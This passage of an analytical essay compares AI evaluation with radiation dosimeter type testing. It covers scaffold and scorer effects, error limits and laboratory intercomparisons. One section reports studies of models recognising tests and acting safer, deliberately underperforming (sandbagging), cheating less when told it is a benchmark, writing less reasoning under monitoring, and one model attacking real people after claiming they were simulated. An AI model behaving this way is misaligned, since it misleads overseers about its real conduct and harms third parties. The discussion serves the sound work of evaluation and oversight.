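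Giving a model more tools can help or hurt. Zhang and colleagues report that a search tool added about 2 points to several models' coding scores. They also report that one company's agent rose from 80% to 100% on its tasks when developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

The effect of a token budget depends on the scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so a limit that is generous in the first could be tight in the second. The typical failed run was 1.6 to 2 times as long as the typical successful one. A slightly lower limit might therefore mostly cut short runs that were going to fail, while a much lower one would also stop runs that would have succeeded.

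Random variation limits how small an effect the institute can detect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 0.267, or four tasks. But single-run noise was about 0.133, or two tasks, even with the temperature set to 0. The institute would have to repeat each run and use many more tasks to separate the effect of a setting from chance.

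Changing the scorer can change an evaluation's conclusion as well as its score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks and used an AI scorer to identify refusals. Using a keyword rule instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. A related experiment replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and changed the scoring method to suit. Scores rose by 4.8 points on a bias test and 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

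*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 scoring prompts and found no feature of their wording that consistently made AI scorers agree more. A suite therefore needs a fixed scoring prompt and a fixed version of the scoring model, and the institute should test what happens when either changes.

The effect of language is harder to isolate. A model may do worse on translated tasks because it is less capable in that language, or because the translation made the tasks harder. The institute would need several independent translations to distinguish these causes.

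### One setting, opposite effects

These experiments show that the same change in conditions can raise one model's score and lower another's, a problem that dosimeters do not have. One scaffold in Gringras's study split each question among several copies of the model and merged their answers. It lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average, largely because splitting the questions often removed the multiple-choice options. On the sycophancy test, however, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

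A badge's relative response at 48 keV is the same whichever X-ray tube produced the photons. An institute can measure it on a few samples and apply the result to every badge of that design. But an evaluation suite's relative response depends on the model under test, so a correction measured on Opus would make Llama's result less accurate.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this problem from more than 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks. It measured how reliably a benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models regardless of scaffold. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the figures for models by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks had tried too few scaffolds.

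An institute would therefore need a panel of varied reference models and should require the suite to meet its limits for each one, not just on average. A new model might still behave unlike any on the panel.

The number of tests also grows quickly when conditions are changed together. With seven influence quantities and two alternative values for each, changing one at a time takes 15 settings, including the reference conditions. Testing every pair of changes adds 84, and testing every combination would take 2,187. The institute would have to choose the pairs most likely to interact, as dosimetry does with energy and angle. Scaffold and token budget are an obvious choice.

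### Low scores from a poor set-up

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its full ability. Under-elicitation means that a model scores low because the laboratory set it up badly. A laboratory that tested GPT-5 only with the general-purpose scaffold would have reported 12%, although the model could reach 46%. With the higher score as the reference, the relative response is 0.26.

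Small technical faults can lower a model's score. El Filali and Bedar note that a model trained with a particular conversation layout may fail dramatically when the evaluator sends it plain text. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a software component from the one the grading program used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt part of the software with that version and the grading program then crashed, so the runs failed for a reason unrelated to the model's coding ability. A model may also underperform deliberately, which is a separate problem.

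For a dangerous capability, the reference conditions should be the best set-up the laboratory can find. Adding a margin to the score from a convenient set-up would not work, because nobody knows in advance whether that score is 5% or 74% too low. The laboratory should put a stated amount of effort into improving the prompts, tools and scaffold, and the certificate should record that effort. If the laboratory tries 20 set-ups and reports the highest score, luck will inflate the result, so it should run the best set-up again on fresh tasks.

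The password-locked models described earlier could test whether this search works. For safety properties such as refusal, the laboratory should do the opposite and look for the realistic conditions in which the model refuses least.

### A worked type test

Suppose a certifier wants to type-test a suite that measures hacking ability, and borrows the dosimetry limits of 0.71 and 1.67. It tests one reference model under nine settings. The scores in the table are invented.

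| Change from reference conditions | Score (invented) | Relative response | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Prompts reworded | 47% | 0.94 | Yes |
| General-purpose scaffold | 30% | 0.60 | No |
| Search tool added | 56% | 1.12 | Yes |
| Token budget halved | 41% | 0.82 | Yes |
| New random samples | 49% | 0.98 | Yes |
| Different AI scorer | 54% | 1.08 | Yes |
| Tasks translated into Portuguese | 44% | 0.88 | Yes |
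| General-purpose scaffold and half the budget | 19% | 0.38 | No |

The suite fails with the general-purpose scaffold. The two changes in the last row interact. If they acted independently, the relative response would be 0.60 × 0.82, or 0.49, and the score would be about 25%. The actual score is lower, perhaps because the general-purpose scaffold wastes tokens. The suite passes with the added search tool, but that result is also a warning, because it shows that the reference conditions did not bring out the model's full ability.

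An evaluation can meet the limits and still lead to the wrong decision. If the law required safeguards for any model that scores 45% or more, this model would need them if tested under reference conditions, but not if tested with half the budget or with the tasks in Portuguese, even though both settings are within the limits.

The certifier must also decide how to treat statistical uncertainty. Vlahović and colleagues accepted a dosimeter's result if any part of its uncertainty bar reached the permitted range. That rule does little harm when the reference dose has an uncertainty of less than 5%. In an evaluation of 100 tasks, however, a score of 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39%. If the reference score of 50% is treated as exact, the relative response lies between 0.42 and 0.78, and the suite would pass. A suite with 2,500 tasks and the same score would fail, because the interval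 would shrink to 0.56–0.64. The rule would therefore reward small, imprecise suites, so the certifier should require the whole interval to lie within the limits.

### Why dose limits do not fit percentages

Ratio limits suit dose because dose has a true zero and no practical ceiling, but a percentage score stops at 100. If the reference score is 60% or higher, no change can exceed the upper limit of 1.67, because that would require a score above 100%. At low scores, a model that solves two tasks in 100 under reference conditions and one after a change has a relative response of 0.5, so the suite would fail because of a single task.

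The verdict can also depend on whether the certifier counts successes or failures. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests under reference conditions and 96% when they are reworded. Its relative response for refusals is 0.98, which looks excellent. But the share of dangerous requests it answers doubles from 2% to 4%, giving a relative response of 2, well outside the limits.

Comparing odds removes this inconsistency. The odds of refusal fall from 49 to 1 to 24 to 1, a ratio of 0.49, and the odds of an answer rise by the reciprocal, a factor of 2.04. With limits of 0.5 and 2, the suite fails on both measures. Hardy and colleagues also use a log-odds scale, partly because ordinary statistical approximations can mislead when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

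An odds ratio can be infinite, as it is for the agent that improved from 80% to 100%, and few legislators would know what a ratio of 0.49 implies for public safety. There is also no obvious reason to choose limits of 0.5 and 2 over 0.33 and 3. The ±40% limit in dosimetry is a convention too, but physicists can compare it with the known gap between Hp(10) and effective dose.

If the suite serves only to apply a threshold, it would be better to require that no permitted change of conditions move a reference model across that threshold. This avoids ratios. It works only if the panel includes models near the threshold, because a very weak or very strong model would stay on the same side whatever the certifier changed.

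### How narrow the rated range may be

A suite's author can meet almost any limit by narrowing the rated range. In the worked example, permitting only the original scaffold would remove both failures. Whether this is honest depends on who controls the conditions of use.

IEC 61526 includes an energy range for diagnostic medicine but excludes dosimeters for pulsed radiation, which many medical X-ray machines produce. The exclusion reflects a weakness in the instruments. Of 13 models of active dosimeter in a comparison the IAEA reported in 2007, only three gave satisfactory results in both of the pulsed X-ray beams used, although the active dosimeters had been more accurate than most passive ones in ordinary reference radiation. IEC directs users to separate specifications for pulsed fields, so a hospital can find a suitable instrument, but a buyer who looks only at the energy range could choose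 the wrong one.

A narrow range is reasonable for a finished AI product. If a company sells a customer-service agent and controls its scaffold, tools and budget, a certifier can test and certify only that combination. Hardy and colleagues' results support this approach, since rankings of fixed combinations were much more reliable than rankings of models alone.

The same range would be a loophole for a model with downloadable weights, or one that outsiders can connect to their own software. Attackers can choose another scaffold, spend more on tokens and keep whatever works. Certifying the model's hacking ability with one weak scaffold would leave out the conditions that matter most.

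As IEC does for dosimeters, a regulator could set minimum rated ranges, with one for closed products and a wider one for models that others can build on. The wider range might include the best publicly available scaffolds, large token budgets, several languages and, where users can remove the safeguards, a version without them. An evaluation suite's developer could extend the range but not reduce it. If the suite could not meet its limits over the whole wider range, the certifier would have to refuse to approve it for models that others can build on, even if it worked well for closed products.

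## When the wearer, the model or its developer changes the reading

In a type test, the institute's staff fix the badge to a phantom and aim the beam at it. At work, the wearer decides where the badge goes and may forget it, wear it in the wrong place or have a reason to keep the reading low. In an AI evaluation, the model under test or the company that built it can interfere with the result.

### Badges in lockers and under aprons

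A badge that spends the month in a locker records only natural background, so its owner appears to have received no dose at work, while one left in an X-ray room records a dose nobody received. The reading also depends on where the badge is worn. A lead apron stops most of the X-rays that scatter off a patient, so a cardiologist's badge may read a tenth as much under the apron as over it. A dosimetry service can allow for either position only if it knows which one the cardiologist used.

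A 2025 call for research proposals, EURAMET's *Supporting regulation in Europe by developing appropriate type testing requirements*, argues that some national requirements for dosimeters are too strict, because the risk they reduce is sometimes smaller than the risk of wrong results from the wearer's behaviour. The call gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the squares of independent uncertainties add. If wearing habits contribute an uncertainty of 50% and a technical flaw contributes 10%, the total is √(50² + 10²), or about 51%. Removing the flaw would only reduce the total to 50%. This reasoning applies to small flaws, but careful wearing won't correct a design that reads several times too low in soft X-rays.

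### Lead covers at Fukushima

Some wearers change the reading on purpose, or under pressure. On 1 December 2011, almost nine months after the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, nine workers there covered their dosimeters with small lead plates for three hours. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nine Workers at Fukushima Plant Faked Dosimeter Readings* (2012) reports that a supervisor suggested this so they could keep working. The nine worked under Build-Up, a construction company working for an affiliate of TEPCO, the plant's operator.

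The workers' dosimeters sounded an alarm at high radiation levels, and anyone who reached 50 mSv in a year had to stop work for a time. According to *TEPCO subcontractor used lead to fake dosimeter readings at Fukushima plant*, a senior Build-Up official had the workers make the lead covers themselves. The official first denied this, then admitted it. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Japan investigating if Fukushima workers hid radiation exposure* (2012) that, according to Build-Up's president, the official had described it as a single occasion.

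The newspaper Asahi Shimbun broke the story in July 2012, using a recording of the meeting between the supervisor and the workers. In August, TEPCO and its affiliate tested a cover and found that 3 mm of lead lowered readings by about 30%, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Lead shields masked radiation readings up to 30%*. Such a plate would stop roughly that share of caesium-137 gamma rays. The companies corrected the dose records of five workers. Tada (2012) reported that by December the labour ministry had told both companies to supervise subcontractors more closely, and the government was about to order eight companies to end the illegal staffing arrangement behind the work.

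A 30% reduction gives a relative response of 0.70, just below the IEC's lower limit of 0.71 for photon energy and angle. The covers therefore lowered the readings by about as much as an approved dosimeter may under-read in normal use, so a dosimetry service would have had little reason to question any one of those readings. A worker who used a cover all year would have received about 71 mSv by the time the dosimeter showed 50 mSv.

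### Cars that recognised the approval test

A product that contains software may be able to recognise its own approval test, whereas a badge can't distinguish a calibration beam from the radiation in a nuclear plant. Laboratories tested cars' emissions on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds that every manufacturer knew. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the emission controls fully only then. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

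The discovery began with researchers at West Virginia University, who worked outside the approval system. They drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and in 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model exceeded the American emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35.

Many makers' diesels emitted more on the road than in the laboratory, so the European Union was already preparing a road test when the scandal added urgency. Since September 2017, new car types have also had to pass a 90-to-120-minute test on public roads. Traffic, weather and portable instruments make the result less repeatable, so the rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides (168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80), and later 1.43 times. Regulators accepted a less precise test because it was harder for a car's software to recognise. They kept the laboratory test as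 well because it is still better for comparing one car with another.

Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software, and investigators could find the code that recognised emissions tests. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and investigators would then have no such code to find.

### What a model may do with a suspicion

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model might act on it. The model might appear safer or more cooperative than it otherwise would, or it might score below its real ability on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging or deliberate underperformance. Under-elicitation, where the tester's poor set-up lowers the score, can look identical in the results. "Deliberate" need only mean that the score falls when the model has cues that a high score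 would have consequences, and need not imply anything about the model's inner life.

Both reactions make a model look less dangerous than it is. There is less evidence for sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That was in January, and several generations of models have appeared since.

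Evidence that models suspect they are being tested has grown quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, recalls in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 spontaneously mentioned that it might be in a test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), based on its pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure includes any runs in which the model raised the question but behaved as it would have otherwise.

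Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43%, is instead the share of transcripts from an automated audit in which the model's internal signals were judged to connect its suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator reviewed the transcripts using interpretability tools, which read those signals. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a connection. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

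A model's written output is a poor guide to what the model has detected. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote markedly less reasoning once the company told them that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models. They built a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal signals, from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an evaluator. They applied it to real conversations and to questions from an honesty benchmark. For every model, the best probe ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random real prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark questions showed no sign that the model suspected a test, and the probe barely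 predicted which answers showed such suspicion. Benchmark questions and real conversations also differ in style, so the probe may have partly detected that difference.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

A model that suspects every test gives an accurate reading if it behaves the same either way. The measured rate of some bad behaviour is

measured rate = q × b₁ + (1 − q) × b₀

where q is the share of test runs that the model recognises, b₁ is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and b₀ is how often it misbehaves in the others. If the model takes real use for real, b₀ is the rate that matters to the public. The 96% figure is an indication of q. A certifier also needs the difference between b₀ and b₁.

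A small experiment gives rough values for both. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered a tempting way to do so. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment.

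The table puts these rates into the formula. It assumes that the models judged none of the runs without the added line to be tests, which is probably not quite true.

| Share of test runs recognised | Fable 5.2, measured rate | Relative response | Fable 5.1, measured rate | Relative response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 1.00 | 57% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 20.5% | 0.60 | 55% | 0.96 |
| 96% | 8.1% | 0.24 | 53.2% | 0.93 |

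With the dosimetry limit of 0.71, a test of Fable 5.1 would pass even if the model recognised every run, but a test of Fable 5.2 would pass only if the model recognised no more than about 37% of runs. The share of runs a model recognises is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to the size of the error.

In other experiments, researchers have edited a model's written reasoning to add or delete a remark that this is a test, then let the model continue. This isolates the effect of the remark because everything else stays the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Schoen and colleagues in which such edits changed how often models took covert actions, and one by Knecht and colleagues in which they had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Researchers at AISI and the company Goodfire concluded that voiced awareness inflates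 measured safety. Part of their evidence, as bharadwaj summarises it, is a comparison of two versions of the open model OLMo that differ only in some additional training.

Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. The tests examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the agent what the evaluation was about made a large difference, while telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the right objective and naming a wrong one shifted success in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often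 stated a wrong objective.

This result complicates any correction, because the relevant influence quantity in Hsu and Arnesen's tests was the model's guess about the purpose of the test. A certifier would therefore need to do more than measure the reading with and without test awareness. A laboratory can't set the guess the way it sets a temperature, and the same prompt may lead two models to different guesses. The comparison with real use also depends on how well the researchers matched the situations, since the real tasks may have been easier.

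A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that nothing is real. This is sensible for a certifier too, because otherwise a model could avoid any adverse finding by stating that it was in a simulation.

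Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models recognising the test. Either could lower the rate of bad behaviour.

### Developers who train towards the test

Fukushima's supervisor and Volkswagen's engineers both wanted a reading on the right side of a limit. An AI developer whose release depends on a known test has the same incentive, and doesn't need to hide anything in the model to act on it. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* points out that companies can train their models to pass specific tests. Carmakers could likewise tune an engine for the speeds in the official schedule without any software to detect the test. (Test questions can also leak into training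 data by accident, which is a different problem.)

Some training of this kind is welcome. If a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and it then refuses them everywhere, the higher score is correct. A certifier can use new tasks to check whether it does. Suppose that after training, a model refuses 98% of the requests in a public suite of 500, but only 84% of 200 fresh requests that experts judge equally difficult. The gap is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 19, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 84% is the better estimate of how the model will behave with requests it was not trained on.

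A developer can also change the reading without meaning to. OpenAI found that during training aimed at capabilities, its o3 and later models increasingly reasoned about the scenario they were in, and that awareness of evaluations had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Penalising a model for writing such reasoning might hide the awareness without removing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that was trained not to voice its suspicions but was still almost as good as the original at inferring from a prompt that it was being tested. A certifier should therefore ask whether a developer has trained on the model's written reasoning before treating its silence about being tested as reassuring.

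### Remedies

More realistic tests reduce q in the formula. UK AISI has extended Petri, an open-source program for alignment tests, with a tool that simulates the surroundings of real deployment. Realism is expensive and has a limit, because nobody may let a model carry out a real attack to see whether it will. Realistic tests are also harder to repeat exactly, as regulators found with cars. Next year's models may recognise a simulation that this year's do not, so the certifier would have to keep measuring how often models recognise it.

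Withholding tests from developers helps prevent training towards the test, but it doesn't address a model that recognises tests in general. It is also hard to do, because when a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer could keep a copy of every task the certifier sends. The certifier would need a contract that forbids this, or a copy of the model on its own machines. It also needs the developer to grant access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

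Researchers can use interpretability to estimate b₀ directly, by suppressing the internal signals associated with tests and observing the model's behaviour. According to Longterm Wiki, when researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, voiced awareness of being tested fell from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The higher rates could be closer to the true value, or the intervention could have damaged the model's judgement. Suppressing unrelated signals of the same strength would help distinguish these explanations. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions sometimes made a model produce empty or degenerate answers.

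To reveal hidden skill, an evaluator can train the model briefly on correct answers and test it again. Brief training can't teach a difficult skill from nothing, so a large jump in score suggests that the model already had the skill. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training consistently brought out the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a jump does not prove sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability threshold, because the certifier wants the higher score whatever caused the lower one. The method does not work for safety properties, because a model trained to misbehave will do so however it behaved before.

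Observation after release largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because most of the tasks are real. It can also catch rare failures. If a model does something seriously wrong once in a million tasks, an evaluation of 1,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of including a case, while a service that handles ten million tasks a day would produce about ten cases daily. For similar reasons, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that oversight should shift its emphasis towards staged release and live monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring in use and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

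Its drawback is that the people who discover the failure may be those it harms. A staged release limits their number, but once a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can't stop the release, and nobody sees most of the use. The developer also usually holds the records. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, commits the company to disclosing cases of misbehaviour, but the commitment is voluntary. The researchers in West Virginia had an advantage because they could put their own instruments in a car and drive it without asking Volkswagen. A regulator could do something similar by sending tasks through ordinary customer accounts, but it would see only the model's answers, and the model might still recognise the tasks as tests.

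## Blind comparisons between laboratories, and how much error is allowed

A regulator could test an AI model blind by sending it test tasks through an ordinary customer account. Dosimetry services already face a similar check. A separate laboratory exposes a batch of their badges to doses it keeps secret, and each service reads its badges and reports the doses it measures. When several services take part, the exercise is called an intercomparison. It covers more than a type test, because the reported dose also depends on the service's staff, reader, software and method of subtracting background.

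### The trumpet curve

The ICRP has long accepted that a recorded dose near the annual limit may differ from the true dose by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Services are allowed larger relative errors at low doses, because some errors do not shrink with the dose. If a service misjudges natural background by 0.05 mSv, the error is half of a 0.1 mSv dose but only 1% of a 5 mSv dose. On a graph, the permitted range narrows as the dose rises, so dosimetrists call it the trumpet curve.

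ISO 14146, the standard for periodic tests of dosimetry services, expresses the curve as a formula. The IAEA's *Corroboration of External Exposure Monitoring* (2024) gives the version from the standard's 2018 edition:

Lowest permitted response = 0.71 × [1 − (2H₀/1.33) / (H₀/1.33 + H)]

Highest permitted response = 1.67 × [1 + H₀ / (4H₀ + H)]

H is the reference dose. H₀ is the lower dose limit, the smallest dose the laboratory should give badges in the test. For whole-body badges it is 0.1 mSv. As H grows, the terms containing H₀ shrink toward zero and the limits approach 0.71 and 1.67, the type-test limits for energy and angle.

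At 0.8 mSv, the lower limit is 0.71 × (1 − 0.150/0.875) = 0.59 and the upper limit is 1.67 × (1 + 0.1/1.2) = 1.81, so a service may report from 0.47 to 1.45 mSv. At 5 mSv, the limits are 0.69 and 1.70, so it may report from 3.4 to 8.5 mSv.

An older curve gives H₀ a different meaning. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Results of the performance test for quality assessment of personal radiation dosimetry*, take it from the ICRP and define H₀ as the recording level, the smallest dose a service has to enter in a worker's record. They set it at 0.2 mSv:

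Lowest permitted response = (1/1.5) × [1 − 2H₀ / (H₀ + H)]

Highest permitted response = 1.5 × [1 + H₀ / (2H₀ + H)]

| Reference dose | 2018 edition, H₀ = 0.1 mSv | Older curve, H₀ = 0.2 mSv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 mSv | 0.59 to 1.81 | 0.40 to 1.75 |
| 5 mSv | 0.69 to 1.70 | 0.62 to 1.56 |

The newer curve is stricter about low readings, which endanger workers, and more lenient about high ones. ISO's 2024 edition still defines H₀ as the lower dose limit and adds a requirement at reference conditions.

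The value of H₀ can decide whether a badge passes. In 2023 and 2024 the IAEA tested three dosimetry services, two of which monitor workers who handle treated water at Fukushima Daiichi. When beta radiation arrived at 45 degrees, the three services' finger badges had average responses of 0.60, 0.67 and 0.72. All of them passed, because H₀ for finger badges is 1 mSv, which puts the lower limit at 0.52 for the 5 mSv dose they received. With the whole-body value of H₀, the limit would have been 0.69, and two averages would have been too low. Of the 136 badges in the whole exercise, only one, an eye-lens badge, fell outside its limits.

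### One reading in ten

ISO lets up to a tenth of a service's irradiated badges fall outside the curve, which means at most two in a test of 22. The rule applies to each service separately, so one service's good results cannot offset another's bad ones.

With so few badges, luck strongly affects whether a service passes. Suppose each of a service's badges has an independent 10% chance of falling outside the curve. The service just meets the standard in the long run, but it has only a 62% chance of passing a test of 22 badges. At 5% per badge, the chance of passing is 91%, and at 20% it is still 15%. Real errors are less independent, since a service that misjudges one kind of radiation will probably misread every badge exposed to it.

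The American standard ignores outliers as such and looks at the average error and the spread. For each badge, the organiser calculates the error as a fraction of the reference dose. If B is the average of these fractions and S is their standard deviation, the service passes when

B² + S² ≤ L²

where L is 0.3 for ordinary photon exposures. The two rules can disagree. A service whose badges all read 35% high on a 5 mSv dose has no outliers under ISO's rule, but it fails the American one, because 0.35² is 0.12 and the limit is 0.09. Another service might read 20 badges perfectly and report three times the true dose on the other two. It passes ISO's rule with exactly the permitted number of outliers, but its B² + S² is about 0.38, far over the American limit.

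Feng and colleagues applied the American rule to all eight dosimetry services in Taiwan, and all passed. Surveyors visited each service and drew 28 badges at random from its stock. In many intercomparisons the services post their own badges, so a service could in principle send its best ones and read them with unusual care. Laboratories, like AI models, may behave differently when they detect a test.

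### What 121 dosimetry systems reported

The European Radiation Dosimetry Group (EURADOS) runs some of the largest intercomparisons. *EURADOS Intercomparison 2018 for Whole Body Dosemeters* (McWhan, Dobrzynska and colleagues, 2023) describes one with 121 dosimetry systems from 100 institutes in 40 countries. Each system's operator sent 34 badges to a coordinator in England, who forwarded them to laboratories in Greece and the Netherlands. The laboratories irradiated 22 badges per system. The other 12 were spares and controls, and the controls let the operators subtract the dose from background and transport. The badges travelled between the coordinator and the laboratories by van, because airport X-ray scanners might have added to their dose. Electronic dosimeters in the vans recorded no more than 0.017 mSv on any leg.

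The services knew only that the doses would lie between 0.2 mSv and 1 Sv, the photon energies between 30 keV and 1.3 MeV, and the angles within 60 degrees of straight ahead. They could not contact the irradiation laboratories. Some organisations entered several systems or had access to other participants' results, and could have guessed the doses by combining readings. To prevent this, the laboratories irradiated each participant's badges in a random order and varied the doses from one participant to the next. The services learned the true doses only after reporting their measurements.

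The median response for 2,660 Hp(10) readings was 0.96, and 90% of the responses were between 0.66 and 1.35. The lowest was 0, from a badge whose dose the service missed, and the highest was 13.7. McWhan and colleagues judged the readings by the older form of the trumpet curve, whose limits at high doses are 1/1.5 and 1.5, and 6% fell outside it.

Conditions further from the usual calibration gave worse results. For N-60 X-rays (about 48 keV), 4% of readings fell outside the curve when the beam came from straight ahead and 10% when it came from 60 degrees. Film badges were the least reliable, with 14% of readings outside the curve, compared with 6% for thermoluminescent badges and 2% for optically stimulated ones. Film did worse with cobalt-60 gamma rays (19%) than with N-60 X-rays at 60 degrees (6%), possibly because the cobalt exposures included doses of around 350 mSv, which can make film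 too dark to read well.

Most of the outliers came from a few systems. Of the 90 systems that reported skin dose, 78% had no outliers, while 13% had more than two and so would have failed the one-in-ten rule. This suggests that the shared standards are sound and that a few services need to review their own calibration.

The exercise also uncovered a mistake by the organisers. After seeing their draft results, three services independently questioned their readings for the same kind of radiation. The organisers investigated, agreed that something had gone wrong with those irradiations, and left the results off the three services' certificates. They rejected the other complaints. A certifier who copies this procedure would also need to let participants object to draft results, because a surprising result may be the reference laboratory's fault.

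The next photon round began late in 2020 and included 132 systems. *EURADOS intercomparison IC2020ph on whole body dosemeters for photons* (Boziari, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2023) again reports medians very close to 1 and large deviations for a few services.

### Neutrons are harder

Neutron badges do much worse. Chevallier, Fantuzzi and colleagues tested 31 systems of two main kinds in *EURADOS Intercomparison 2022 for Neutron Dosemeters* (2023). Albedo dosimeters detect neutrons that the wearer's body has slowed and scattered back. Track dosimeters contain plastic in which neutrons set charged particles moving. These particles leave microscopic trails of damage, and the laboratory etches the plastic with chemicals and counts the trails. Only 5 of the 11 albedo systems and 16 of the 20 track systems met ISO's one-in-ten rule.

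The trouble came mainly from a change in neutron energy, as the average responses show.

| Neutron field | Albedo systems | Track systems |
|---|---|---|
| Californium-252 source, 5 mSv from straight ahead | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| The same type of source, slowed by heavy water, 0.8 mSv | 3.68 | 1.01 |
| Californium source plus very slow neutrons, 0.6 mSv | 8.18 | 1.79 |

An albedo badge is far more sensitive to slow neutrons than to fast ones. If a service calibrates it with a bare californium source and the wearer works behind thick shielding, which slows neutrons down, the badge will read much too high. At a response of 8.18, a dose of 0.6 mSv is recorded as 4.9 mSv. Albedo systems varied widely around the average, and some stayed within the limits because they had better side shielding or compared the signals behind two different windows in the badge.

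These errors arose even though the exercise was not fully blind. According to *Results of the EURADOS 2022 intercomparison for neutron personal dosemeters (IC2022n)*, services could ask beforehand for simplified information about the neutron energies to choose a suitable calibration factor, as they would in routine work.

The organisers also included badges that had received no neutron dose. Half of the track systems and 27% of the albedo systems still reported a dose for them. An exercise that used only irradiated badges, or published only the median response of all irradiated badges (0.94), would have missed this fault. Neutron dosimetry has national standards, reference fields and decades of practice, yet many services still measure poorly when the radiation differs from the field they calibrated in. AI evaluators should expect at least as much difficulty, because a customer's tasks differ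 from a benchmark in more ways than a radiation field differs from the one used for calibration.

### Different scores for the same AI model

AI laboratories have also reported different scores for the same model on the same test, usually without planning to compare themselves. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, investigated why its leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA-65B a much lower score than Meta had published on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It compared three programs that ran the test:

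| Program | How it chose the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU's original code | The likeliest of the letters A to D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | The letter the model actually wrote | 63.7% | 57.1% |
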